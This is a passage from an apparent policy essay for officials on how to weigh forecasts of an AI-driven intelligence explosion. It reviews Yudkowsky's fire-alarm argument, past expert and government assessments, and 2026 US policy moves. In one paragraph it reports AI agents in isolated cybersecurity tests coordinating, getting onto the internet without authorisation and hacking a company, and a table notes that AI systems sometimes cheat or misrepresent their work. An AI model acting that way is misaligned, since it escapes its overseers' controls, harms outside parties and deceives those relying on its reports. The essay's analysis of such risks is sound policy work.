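On this evidence, groups fail mainly when the danger is unclear, and the danger from automated AI research is currently unclear. That is a reason to expect some privately concerned officials to stay silent. Governments might also wait for one another, with a small country assuming that Washington or Beijing will act. But the students had only a few minutes and could not compare notes, whereas officials have years and can commission research. There is also an easy remedy. Everyone in a meeting can write down a probability before anyone speaks, so that nobody mistakes a colleague's calm expression for an estimate of the risk.

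### Whether an alarm would ever sound

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) drew on the smoke experiment to argue that AGI would never produce a signal that works like a fire alarm. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But people leave when an alarm rings because everyone knows that everyone has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky argued that there would be warning signs of AGI, but experts would always be able to dispute what they meant.

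Part of the argument rests on two main historical examples. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi had doubts about a chain reaction. Yudkowsky argues that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same whether the invention is fifty years off or two. Progress also depends on whoever knows most, so an expert with average knowledge of the field can be sincerely pessimistic while a rival laboratory is nearly finished.

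Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel at which most of the AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers: a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and a score of 80 to 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, the best Winograd score had risen from between 50 and 60 percent to about 70, still below the forecast threshold but much closer to it. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence about the distant future hadn't come from a worked-out model of progress. This is one anecdote from an interested party, but anyone can put the same question to other researchers.

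Grace (2021) disputed the claim that fire alarms work by making action respectable. According to a summary of *Beyond fire alarms*, people often ignore real alarms, and participants in one experiment kept filling in questionnaires while an alarm sounded. If Grace is right, the lack of a fire alarm for AGI matters less. Grace agreed that people tend to be less cautious about risks when others are watching, but thought that fear of looking scared was only one possible reason.

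Events since 2017 fit much of what Yudkowsky predicted. He thought it might become respectable at a late stage to say that AGI was ten years away, but expected experts to keep disagreeing even then. In November 2026, prominent people openly predicted fully automated AI research within about a year, while Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. But continued disagreement would also be consistent with AGI being decades away. By Yudkowsky's own argument, the absence of an alarm is not evidence either way about timing.

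In practice, people decide for themselves which events count as an alarm. A software engineer's 2026 post, *Pulling the Fire Alarm*, lists what finally persuaded the engineer to raise one, including an instruction at work to stop writing code by hand, a frontier model partly withheld because of its dangerous capabilities, and AI's solution of the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem. The engineer had first considered doing so more than three years earlier. Another reader would choose different events, so a government that wants a shared signal has to agree on one beforehand.

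### What a warning costs the person who gives it

An official can believe a warning and still have good personal reasons to keep quiet. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will begin within five years. If the official warns the public and no explosion begins, the official's career suffers 5 units of damage. If the official stays silent and one does begin, the damage is 10 units, which is fairly small for a disaster because everybody else was wrong too. The expected damage is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, from warning and 0.1 × 10, or 1, from silence. On these invented numbers, silence is safer for the official until the chance passes one in three, although the public might want to hear about it at one in a hundred. Lyman Briggs, who feared a congressional investigation if uranium research came to nothing, was responding to the same kind of incentive.

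Ministers also have a budgetary reason to dismiss sudden change. If an event has a 5 percent chance of starting in any given year, a minister who serves for two years has about a 10 percent chance of being in office when it does. Over twenty years the chance that it starts is 64 percent. Preparation is therefore a reasonable use of the country's money, but most ministers would have to fund it from this year's budget and would leave office before the event began.

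One partial remedy is to ask officials for probabilities instead of warnings. An official who gives ten separate events a 10 percent chance each should expect about nine of them not to happen, and a superior who understands that can't count those nine as false alarms.

Soares reports that the US elected officials he has spoken with since mid-2023 have been more open to the subject in private than its reputation suggests. He describes a dinner where people who were worried about AI brought up terrorists using it. An elected official answered that he had a more urgent fear, that AI would improve itself, become superintelligent and wipe out humanity, possibly within three years.

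The story is good evidence that at least one such official exists, but weak evidence of how many there are. Soares doesn't name the official, and because he campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, politicians who dine with him are probably more interested in the subject than most. Guests may also agree with their company out of politeness, though this one went further than the others at the table. An anonymous survey asking legislators what they believe, and what they think their colleagues believe, would be much better evidence. If legislators were much more worried than they thought their colleagues were, they would be in the same position as the students in the smoke.

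### When expecting continuity is right

People who expect things to stay much the same are usually right. Large jumps were rare even in AI Impacts' survey of technology, which favoured trends that seemed likely to contain them. An official who rejected every prediction of upheaval without reading it would have an excellent record and save a lot of time. This habit fails only in rare cases, but mistakes in those cases can do the most harm.

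The demand for strong evidence is also sound. Suppose an official starts with a 1 percent chance that a claim is true, then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The chance rises to about 9 percent. To reach even odds, the evidence would have to be 99 times as likely if the claim is true. So the official can accept good evidence and still think the claim is probably wrong. But a 9 percent chance may be enough to act on, since engineers routinely build flood defences against an event with a 1 percent chance of happening in any year.

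Belief in sudden change is also subject to distortion. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University (and is not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan), describes several causes in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026). He notes that films and novels have made runaway machines familiar, which can make them seem more likely than they are. He also points out that alarm is good publicity for AI companies, especially Anthropic as it prepares to sell shares to the public.

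Both points are fair but have limits. Familiar fiction also makes the subject easy to laugh off. Commercial interest is a good reason to check what a company reports about its own models, as METR did, but it can't explain the worries of people with nothing to sell. A company that wants to avoid regulation also has a commercial interest in legislators believing that progress will be slow and manageable.

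Kaplan's best argument is that computers have helped to write programs for decades, and that real processes of improvement almost always level off. He imagines a browser that cuts the time it takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, then to a tenth of a second, but can never fetch the page before the user asks for it. That limit is real, but the browser in his example has already become a hundred times faster without reaching it.

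Group pressure can also favour belief. In an office where most people expect an intelligence explosion, a doubter may stay quiet for the same reason as the students in the smoke. People who have learned about exponential growth bias can become too ready to extrapolate every curve. A person who has spent years warning of a disaster, or has built a career on it, has something to lose by deciding that it won't come.

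Any of these biases can help to explain a belief without making it false. If officials would dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion whether or not it was true, their dismissal is not evidence for or against it, and an adviser should set it aside. The same goes for the alarm of believers who would have reacted that way to any new model.

### Telling reasoned doubt from reflex

An adviser can get a sense of whether a colleague has thought about sudden change by asking questions that are hard to answer without having done so.

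1. Which step do you think fails? Erdil has an answer: he doubts that better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, could carry progress very far. "It sounds like science fiction" doesn't identify a step.
2. What could happen in the next year that would change your mind, and by how much? A useful answer might be that AI completing half of a laboratory's research without people, while progress kept speeding up, would move the doubter from 5 percent to 25. Someone who would be persuaded only by superintelligence itself has chosen a test that leaves no time to respond.
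3. What is the least impressive thing you are confident AI won't do within two years? This is Yudkowsky's question to the panel. Failing it is a mark against the doubter's model of AI's abilities, though such a person could still be right that research would hit a bottleneck.
4. Would you still hesitate if all your colleagues gave the same probability as you and thought it proper to act on it? Yudkowsky suggests imagining this. If the hesitation goes away, it was about the colleagues.
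5. Would you accept the same reason from the other side? "Experts have often been wrong" counts equally against the experts who expect steady progress.
6. Do you doubt the claim or dislike the remedy? Kaplan argues that nobody could enforce a ban on superintelligence, because data centres have many uses. That is an argument against a ban, and it has no bearing on whether automated research would accelerate.

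John Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is sceptical that AI's current path leads to human extinction but leaves room to revise that view. In a comment that Soares quotes, he says his scepticism "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part". He supports prudent steps against the worst outcomes anyway. He would still need to say what evidence would change his mind.

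Believers should face the same questions, except that for the second they should say what result would make an explosion look less likely. Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that anyone who proposed a fire alarm for AGI would probably fail to convince him that they knew anything about when AGI would arrive. He may have judged the proposals he expected fairly, but a minister should want an adviser to do more than predict that no evidence will be good enough.

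A practised speaker can answer all six questions well and never change position. The adviser should therefore record the answers and the date by which each named result was supposed to matter, then revisit them on that date. If the result has arrived, the doubter can either give the higher probability or explain what was wrong with the test.

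## Learning from earlier expert and official assessments

Expert groups, governments and think tanks have published doubts about a sudden shift to superintelligence since at least 2009, so an adviser can now check earlier assessments against later events. Some assessors judged an intelligence explosion false or very unlikely, others too uncertain to guide policy, and others less urgent than harms AI was already causing. A technical argument against an explosion may be wrong. Real uncertainty can still be a poor reason to do nothing. A judgement that something can wait depends on how soon it is expected, so it can become wrong over time even if it was right when it was made.

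### The Asilomar panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a panel to study AI's long-term effects. AAAI asked the panel to consider the nature and timing of possible successes, including computers that surpass human intelligence. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants. They conferred by email and phone for several months, then met in California in February 2009.

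Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. Their interim report contains no technical argument against the mechanism. The closest it comes to evidence is a remark that AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", at a pace that AI scientists found somewhat disappointing.

Some members of the panel wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better, which they hoped would also show how likely one was. But the group proposed telling the public about the "low likelihood" of radical outcomes. The panel couldn't know much about the probability of an event it still needed to define. It would have been more accurate to tell the public that most of the panel was sceptical and that nobody had done the analysis.

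In 2009, slow progress was fair evidence that human-level AI wasn't near. That evidence had little bearing on how fast AI would improve once it did its own research, and was soon out of date. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, from about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action" and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. He then described a change of sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear.

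That advance came from neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman noted that nobody had predicted it and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. A panel of leading experts can therefore miss a change that comes from a method most of them have abandoned.

### The argument from complexity

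Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) later wrote in *Rise of Concerns about AI* that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to" what computer scientists understood about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. Thomas Dietterich, AAAI's president at the time, had also been at Asilomar.

One contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) explains the argument more fully. Nearly all interesting reasoning problems, such as proving theorems or finding the best strategy in a game, belong to a class called NP-hard. As far as anyone knows, the computation needed to solve such a problem grows exponentially with its size. If each added element doubles the computation, a computer a million times more powerful can solve problems only about 20 elements larger. An explosion would therefore require AI to keep discovering structures that simplify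 the problems.

The complexity argument gives a reason to expect ideas to get harder to find, but it doesn't show how much harder. The exponential growth in computation applies to methods that must solve every case exactly, whereas researchers have improved AI with approximations that work well on the cases that arise in practice. Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, don't show whether AI could find such approximations faster than they ran out. The complexity argument was never strong enough to rule out an intelligence explosion, though no later event has refuted it.

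Dietterich and Horvitz conceded that nobody had explored the possibility formally, and that self-improvement might still produce "significant jumps in competencies". They judged the risk of losing control of AI to be "very small and far in the future", but wanted researchers to study it anyway. In the meantime they urged work on nearer problems, including cyberattacks and systems that carry out instructions in ways nobody intended. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident that supports this advice. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation, but they coordinated, got onto the internet without authorisation and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face.

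### Two reports from 2016

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford was Horvitz's idea, and according to GeekWire, he and his wife endowed it. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), considered how AI might change American life by 2030. Five of its 17 authors had been at Asilomar, so the two assessments were not fully independent.

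AI100 (2016) covered eight areas, from transport to entertainment. It found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", partly because nobody had built a machine with self-sustaining long-term goals. The finding concerned the near future, but Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* presented it as a reason to forget about robot attacks, "at least anytime soon".

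An article reposted by gotcha! quotes two critics of the report. The computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that there was no imminent threat but asked whether the outlook was too rosy. The physicist Max Tegmark objected to a much stronger claim, that superhuman robots are probably impossible. A reader who accepted that there was no imminent threat could easily have accepted the stronger claim too.

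The third AI100 report came out in November 2026. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) summarises it as describing a technology that "has outrun both expectations and governance". Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, notes that it also finds that scaling is hitting limits. Such limits would matter a great deal to a forecast based on ever larger training runs, but less to the hypothesis of a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would run on existing chips.

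In 2016, a federal subcommittee carried out a broader review for the White House, surveying the state of AI and the policy questions it raised after five public workshops and 161 written responses. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes an intelligence explosion but calls it "far from certain" that one is likely or even possible. The council concluded that concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

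The council relied partly on the field's record of overly optimistic predictions. Herbert Simon, for example, predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but it took forty years. The council also pointed out that decades of trying to extend narrow systems, each built for one kind of task, had brought little progress towards general AI.

The argument about narrow systems has weakened most. Researchers told the government which milestones might show that general AI was approaching:

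- a robot that does the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person
- a single method for work that used to need several
- a system that transfers what it learns, so that training in English-to-Spanish translation helps it translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry

Large language models have largely met the last two milestones, while the robot still looks some way off. The council rightly recommended regular reports to senior officials on such milestones. Officials who followed that advice would have had good reason to reconsider the 2016 estimate several years ago.

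The council also argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. This made sense in 2016, when both views supported better security and more safety research. MIRI, a research institute that worries about superintelligence, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) because the council backed research on longer-term capabilities.

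By 2026 the two views had diverged further. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is possible has a strong reason to make companies report how much of their AI research is automated, while someone who rules it out has little reason to. However, the council did warn that competition might make commercial laboratories more secretive and progress harder to monitor. In 2026, Anthropic cited its rivals as the reason for redacting METR's evidence.

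### Too speculative to guide policy

In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) asked whether leaders should let fear of superintelligence shape their decisions. He was a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which takes no institutional position on the subject. He wrote that nobody could prove or disprove that superintelligence would ever exist, and that predictions of it rested on questionable assumptions. Most of his reasons were specific enough to check.

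| Reason for doubt in 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Developers might run out of good text to train on | Still a constraint, but in mathematics and programming models now learn from their own attempts |
| Investors might not keep paying the rising costs | AI companies are investing a larger share of US output than the Manhattan Project and Apollo programme combined |
| AI makes up facts and copes badly with the unfamiliar | Partly true: AI systems still sometimes cheat, misrepresent their work or fail at tasks |
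| Human ingenuity was behind the "AI discoveries" | Much weaker since AI found proofs of famous mathematical problems |

These were mostly reasons to think superintelligence wasn't near. O'Shaughnessy didn't examine what would happen if AI automated AI research, so the events in the table don't settle that question. The matter is still uncertain, as he said.

His conclusion is harder to defend. He wanted leaders to put other AI problems first until evidence emerged that superintelligence was "more than just science fiction", but he didn't say what evidence would be enough. He also compared the problem to predicting whether China will invade Taiwan. Governments can't be sure about that either, yet they plan for an invasion because they might not have time to prepare if they waited until they were.

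O'Shaughnessy's policy advice doesn't depend on any forecast, and it has lasted better. He told leaders to ask whether concern about superintelligence was diverting resources from existing problems, justifying expensive policies or shutting people out of the debate. His best example was the voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI companies. They covered only models more powerful than any that existed, so the companies largely avoided responsibility for the reliability of products they were already selling. A minister who takes an intelligence explosion seriously should watch for policies that neglect current products in the same way.

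### Less urgent than present harms

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) accepts that superintelligence could be extremely dangerous, but advises policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks because general intelligence "seems remote" and there is "still plenty of time". It gives three main reasons: larger training runs were bringing smaller gains, most AI researchers doubted that scaling would be enough, and there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. Brookings discloses that Meta, which develops AI, is a donor, and attributes the conclusions solely to the authors.

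The claim about AI agents was exaggerated, but it wasn't far from the facts of the time. Eight months later, Anthropic's measure of lightly supervised AI research was still at 1 percent, before rising to 26 percent. The bigger mistake was to infer from AI's poor performance in 2025 that there was plenty of time, since automation could be decades away or only a year or two away when the share is close to zero.

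The commentary illustrates this with a lake that looks almost empty after 60 years of steady doubling and is full after 85. It calls the comparison misleading because exponential growth can't go on forever in a finite system. That is true, but it doesn't show whether growth will stop before or after AI can do the research.

The AAAI (2025) panel on the future of AI research polled 475 researchers, and 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. This result concerns only one route to general intelligence, so it isn't a forecast of when general intelligence will arrive. A researcher could give that answer and still expect someone to find a better method within two years, perhaps with AI's help.

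The dismissal of superintelligence as "less urgent" combines two claims, that present harms are serious and that superintelligence is far off. Later events have weakened only the second claim, but the ranking depended on it. Of the three kinds of dismissal, this one has weakened the most since 2025. Legislators can still decide that fraud or discrimination by AI systems deserves more of their time, but they can no longer assume that superintelligence is far off, so they now need to compare the costs and the chances of success.

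### Assessments that assume the event

Some recent work avoids the argument over dates. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), considers how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China without judging whether or when AGI will arrive. It assumes that AGI already exists or is imminent, then uses "informed speculation" based on the history of the two countries' rivalry.

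CNAS's main finding is that building AGI wouldn't automatically make either country dominant. A government would still have to turn AGI into wealth, military power or influence more cheaply than it could gain them by other means. CNAS also warns that the arrival of AGI might not be a distinct or observable event. It recommends that the US government develop a way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems.

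This approach lets officials find weaknesses in their plans without first agreeing on a forecast, but it doesn't show how much they should spend. The CNAS study also isn't evidence that AGI is coming, because that is its starting assumption. Since CNAS defines AGI as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, the study's finding about dominance may not apply to superintelligence.

Economists use equations in a similar way. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, for example, work out the conditions under which their model produces a singularity. If a central bank charted such a path beside one for ordinary growth, the chart would show a possible outcome, and readers would need a separate estimate of its probability.

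The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a broader review of what AI can do, the risks it poses and the safeguards against them. According to Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape* (2026), Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, which involved more than 100 experts and had an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Chan and colleagues cite what may be its most relevant finding on automated research, that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI. If people did less of the research themselves, they would depend more on that kind of oversight.

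At least five people, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, contributed to both that review and the paper by Chan and colleagues, so an adviser who cites both shouldn't present them as separate opinions. But the review's contributors also include Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly.

### Who signed in September 2026

The list of 22 authors on the paper by Chan and colleagues shows how opinion has moved. Horvitz reported a panel's scepticism in 2009 and called the risk of losing control very small and far off in 2015, but in 2026 he signed this paper, which calls preparation for an intelligence explosion "an urgent priority". Sheila McIlraith, who was also at Asilomar and now chairs the committee that manages AI100, signed too. Some other names, such as Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, add little evidence of a shift because they had written about a software-driven explosion the year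 before.

Their views changed most clearly on timing. The paper says that full automation of AI research within a few years "should be taken seriously", which is hard to reconcile with "far in the future". Their view of how likely an explosion is may have changed less, because the paper claims only that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible. Someone whose estimate rose from 1 percent to 10 percent could honestly have signed both documents. These are only two of the 25 people on the 2009 panel, but the absence of the others doesn't show that they disagree, since some may never have been asked.

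Four of the authors list an affiliation with an AI company: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Horvitz of Microsoft, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the economist Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Anthropic. As with other industry warnings, their companies could gain if the paper excites investors or leads to rules that hold back smaller competitors. The paper itself warns that badly designed controls might let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

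But the paper also recommends that governments consider compulsory reporting, auditors inside the companies and ways to pause some research, all of which would cost these companies money and limit their freedom. Their commercial interest is a stronger reason to question the paper's evidence than its recommendations. The paper's figure for the share of Anthropic's code written by AI comes from a company report that Clark co-wrote. An adviser can treat the signatures as some evidence that opinion has changed, but should look for outside checks on figures like that one.

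### When "no consensus" becomes "unlikely"

The White House report of 2016 shows how a disagreement can turn into a confident forecast on its way to the reader.

| Part of the report | What it says about general AI |
|---|---|
| Footnote | Experts' dates range from 2030 to centuries away |
| Main text | The consensus of private-sector experts is that it is at least decades away |
| Cover letter | It is "very unlikely" within 20 years |

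A minister who read only the letter would not have known that some experts expected general AI within 14 years. The report also cites a survey in which half the AI researchers gave at least a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040. If the annual chance were constant, that would imply about a 44 percent chance within the 20 years the council's forecast covered. If the annual chance instead started at zero in 2016 and rose steadily, the total would be about 38 percent, which is still too high to call "very unlikely". According to another footnote, technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin flip, which should have made the council wary of its own forecast.

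The forecast could still turn out right, since the 20 years don't end until 2036. The error was to report a wide range of opinion as if nearly everyone held a view at one end of the range.

Suppose six experts put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 2 percent and four put it at 60 percent. "No consensus" is an accurate summary. "Experts think it unlikely" describes the majority but leaves out the four who disagree, and the average of all ten estimates is about 25 percent. A campaigner who says "experts warn of an explosion" leaves out the other six. The disagreement may also matter less than it seems. A precaution that costs £10 million and would prevent a £1 billion loss is worth buying at any probability above 1 percent, so all ten experts should support it.

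Waiting for experts to agree may not help. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the main debates about AI's future are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes over time, rather than about the technology itself. If they are right, better data won't get everyone to agree on whether AGI would transform society. Better data could still narrow the dispute over whether automated research would speed itself up, because that depends partly on quantities companies can measure.

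The United Nations has given its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence a better instruction, which is to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus (*Preliminary Report*, 2026). A civil servant can do the same in a sentence or two. The 2016 cover letter could have said that experts' predictions for the arrival of general AI ranged from 2030 to centuries away, and that half of the researchers in one survey saw at least an even chance of it by 2040.

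## Judging how governments have responded

Assessments are easier to produce than policies, so an adviser also needs to know what governments have done. A good test is whether a government has acted in a way that makes sense only if AI progress might suddenly accelerate. Vocabulary is a poorer guide, because US agencies have been under orders since September 2026 to call all AI "Super Intelligence", whatever they think about its future.

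Few actions meet that standard fully, but some come much closer than others. Testing new models for dangerous abilities is sensible even if progress stays steady. Requiring companies to report how much of their AI research is done by AI is harder to explain unless a government is worried about a feedback loop. Suppose 90 percent of governments that take an intelligence explosion seriously would open a testing institute, and 60 percent of other governments would too. An outsider who saw a 20 percent chance that a government took it seriously should raise that to only 27 percent after learning that it had an institute. If 40 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second would adopt the reporting rule, learning that a government had adopted it should raise the outsider's estimate from 20 to 67 percent.

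The test can miss belief, because governments make some plans in secret and some officials who worry in private have no power to act. A government that fails the test has kept the hypothesis out of its public policy, but people within the government may still believe it.

### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration called the rate of change in AI rapid and uncertain and raised the problem of keeping AI under human control. It didn't mention AI speeding up its own development, and it didn't commit anyone to a specific action.

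The British government came closer to passing the test with the AI Safety Institute, which it launched at the summit. The institute's purpose, to reduce the risk of surprise from "rapid and unexpected advances in AI", fits the hypothesis well. But most of its work, such as checking whether models can help with cyberattacks, would be worth doing even if there were no prospect of an intelligence explosion.

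France and India chaired the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025, and called it the AI Action Summit. Investment and access to AI took up much more of the agenda. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About 60 countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. A few days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

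The reasons governments gave in Paris were mostly about growth and competition. Those reasons affect how much a country is willing to give up for precautions, but they aren't evidence about how fast automated research would go. The shift between the two summits therefore doesn't show that governments examined the hypothesis and rejected it. Britain's institute also continued much of its work, including testing frontier models, after "safety" was dropped from its name.

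### A forecast from Brussels

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference on the EU budget that AI might approach human reasoning the following year. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, people had expected this to happen only around 2050.

In November more than 70 scientists asked her to withdraw the statement. When asked for its evidence, the Commission had cited, among other things, remarks by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, which the scientists regarded as marketing. The scientists had a good case, because a public official who brings a forecast forward by 24 years should be able to show what changed, and remarks by people who sell AI are not enough evidence.

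The forecast looks better since AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, though AI's abilities remain uneven. "Approach human reasoning" is so vague that von der Leyen and her critics can both feel vindicated. Her forecast would have been easier to check if she had named a task and a date.

Her statement was also about how close the change was, not how fast it would be, so it doesn't show that the Commission expected an intelligence explosion. She used it to argue that the next seven-year budget had to allow quick responses. If AI progressed ten times faster in one of those seven years, the budget period would contain 16 years of progress at the old rate, and a rigid plan would work badly. But a flexible budget is just as useful for wars and energy crises, so asking for one is weak evidence that a government takes sudden acceleration seriously.

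### David Sacks and the takeoff that hadn't happened

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House adviser David Sacks argued on X that predictions of a rapid takeoff had failed. According to those predictions, he wrote, the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and soon become superintelligent. Instead, the leading models had similar scores and were developing different strengths, and companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought shouldn't be possible if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff. He added that the situation could change.

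Sacks described the market of August 2025 accurately, and several companies still compete at the frontier. His observations are good evidence that no company had pulled far ahead by then, but much weaker evidence about whether one could, because AI was doing very little AI research. Even seven months later, AI working under light supervision did only 1 percent of Anthropic's work. The hypothesis predicts acceleration after AI takes over most of the research, and even "AI 2027" didn't place that before 2027.

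Close competition doesn't rule out an explosion either. Companies copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff, so they could all speed up together and still have similar scores. Public scores also leave out unreleased models, where a lead would show first.

Events since then have weakened his conclusion without proving the opposite. Anthropic's figure had risen from 1 percent to 26 percent by August 2026, and METR later estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. These figures don't amount to an explosion, but an official who had dismissed the idea as a failed prediction in 2025 would have had no reason to look at them.

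Federal policy also changed during this period, mainly because of cybersecurity. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to tell the government about very large training runs. Trump revoked it in 2025 and told agencies to roll back rules that might hinder AI innovation, as the law firm Pillsbury describes. In June 2026 he signed a new order asking companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government for up to 30 days before release. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance on the tech* calls this a fundamental shift from the earlier hands-off approach.

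An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. BGR is a lobbying firm, and its analysis calls the voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

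The June order also directs agencies to protect their own systems against attacks that use AI. These measures make sense if AI simply keeps getting better at hacking. But a review just before release would be a poor way to watch for an intelligence explosion. At ten times the present pace, a company's internal systems would make ten months of ordinary progress during a 30-day review, so the government would be examining a model far less advanced than the developer's latest. Even the 90-day version would have had this weakness, because the review would begin only once a company had decided to release a model.

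### The order of 29 September 2026

Trump proposed the name "super intelligence" at the United Nations in September 2026, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, and the order mentions no other consultation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

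He signed *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* a week after the speech. It requires the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Where the rule applies, agencies "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms, according to the text quoted in *The government stops saying AI* (2026) by Inside the Suits, a website that tracks whether public promises are kept. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep their wording.

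The most informative part of the order is its definition of Super Intelligence, which Giella reports is whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The law covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Spam filters and programs that recommend films fit that description. The order therefore contains no claim that any machine exceeds human ability, let alone that AI might soon accelerate its own development.

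Its bolder preamble describes AI systems as increasingly able to amplify human ingenuity and calls this a new era. But people can be enthusiastic about what AI can do now whatever they think about how fast it will improve. Trump's remark in December that the technology "might be too super" and requires a little care is closer to a worry about the future, though he didn't connect it with automated research.

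The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November, 60 days, to send the president proposed legislation defining Super Intelligence and to say whether the new definition should replace the one in the statute. No proposal appears to be public, and on 6 December Giella was still giving the old statutory definition as the official meaning. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the draft had to go only to the president. If it is published, an adviser should check whether it separates systems that exceed the best humans from other systems. Such a definition would at least give the government a category for the event it might need to prepare for.

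The new name means that counting uses of the word is no longer a reliable way to measure official attention. On 2 October the government's AI.gov website used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". Inside the Suits found that by 29 October the site had a new title and no longer used "AI". A White House fact sheet had also applied the name retroactively, referring to the previous administration's "SI policies". Searches of federal documents for "superintelligence" will now show a steep rise in late 2026 that reflects a style rule. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House's home page for the renamed site, uses the term for faster data-centre permits, technology exports and a competition for schoolchildren.

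Critics have objected for different reasons. A week before the order, Croxton (2026) explained in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase already had an older meaning. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for language models that have reached superintelligence or are close to it. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence in the older sense, but such a ban would cover spam filters under the order's definition.

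Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the name but shares the critics' worry about confusion. He renamed the think tank's AI programme and released a browser extension that changes "AI" to "SI" on every page. But in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, he advises this and future administrations not to use the term for just any algorithm. He reserves it for persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several ways. Because such systems might automate their own research, he treats the subject as an urgent question of national readiness. He accepts much more of the hypothesis than the order reflects, which is partly why he wants the word used more narrowly.

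### An accord without a regulator

On the day he signed the order, Trump and the leaders of six companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control it calls for:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
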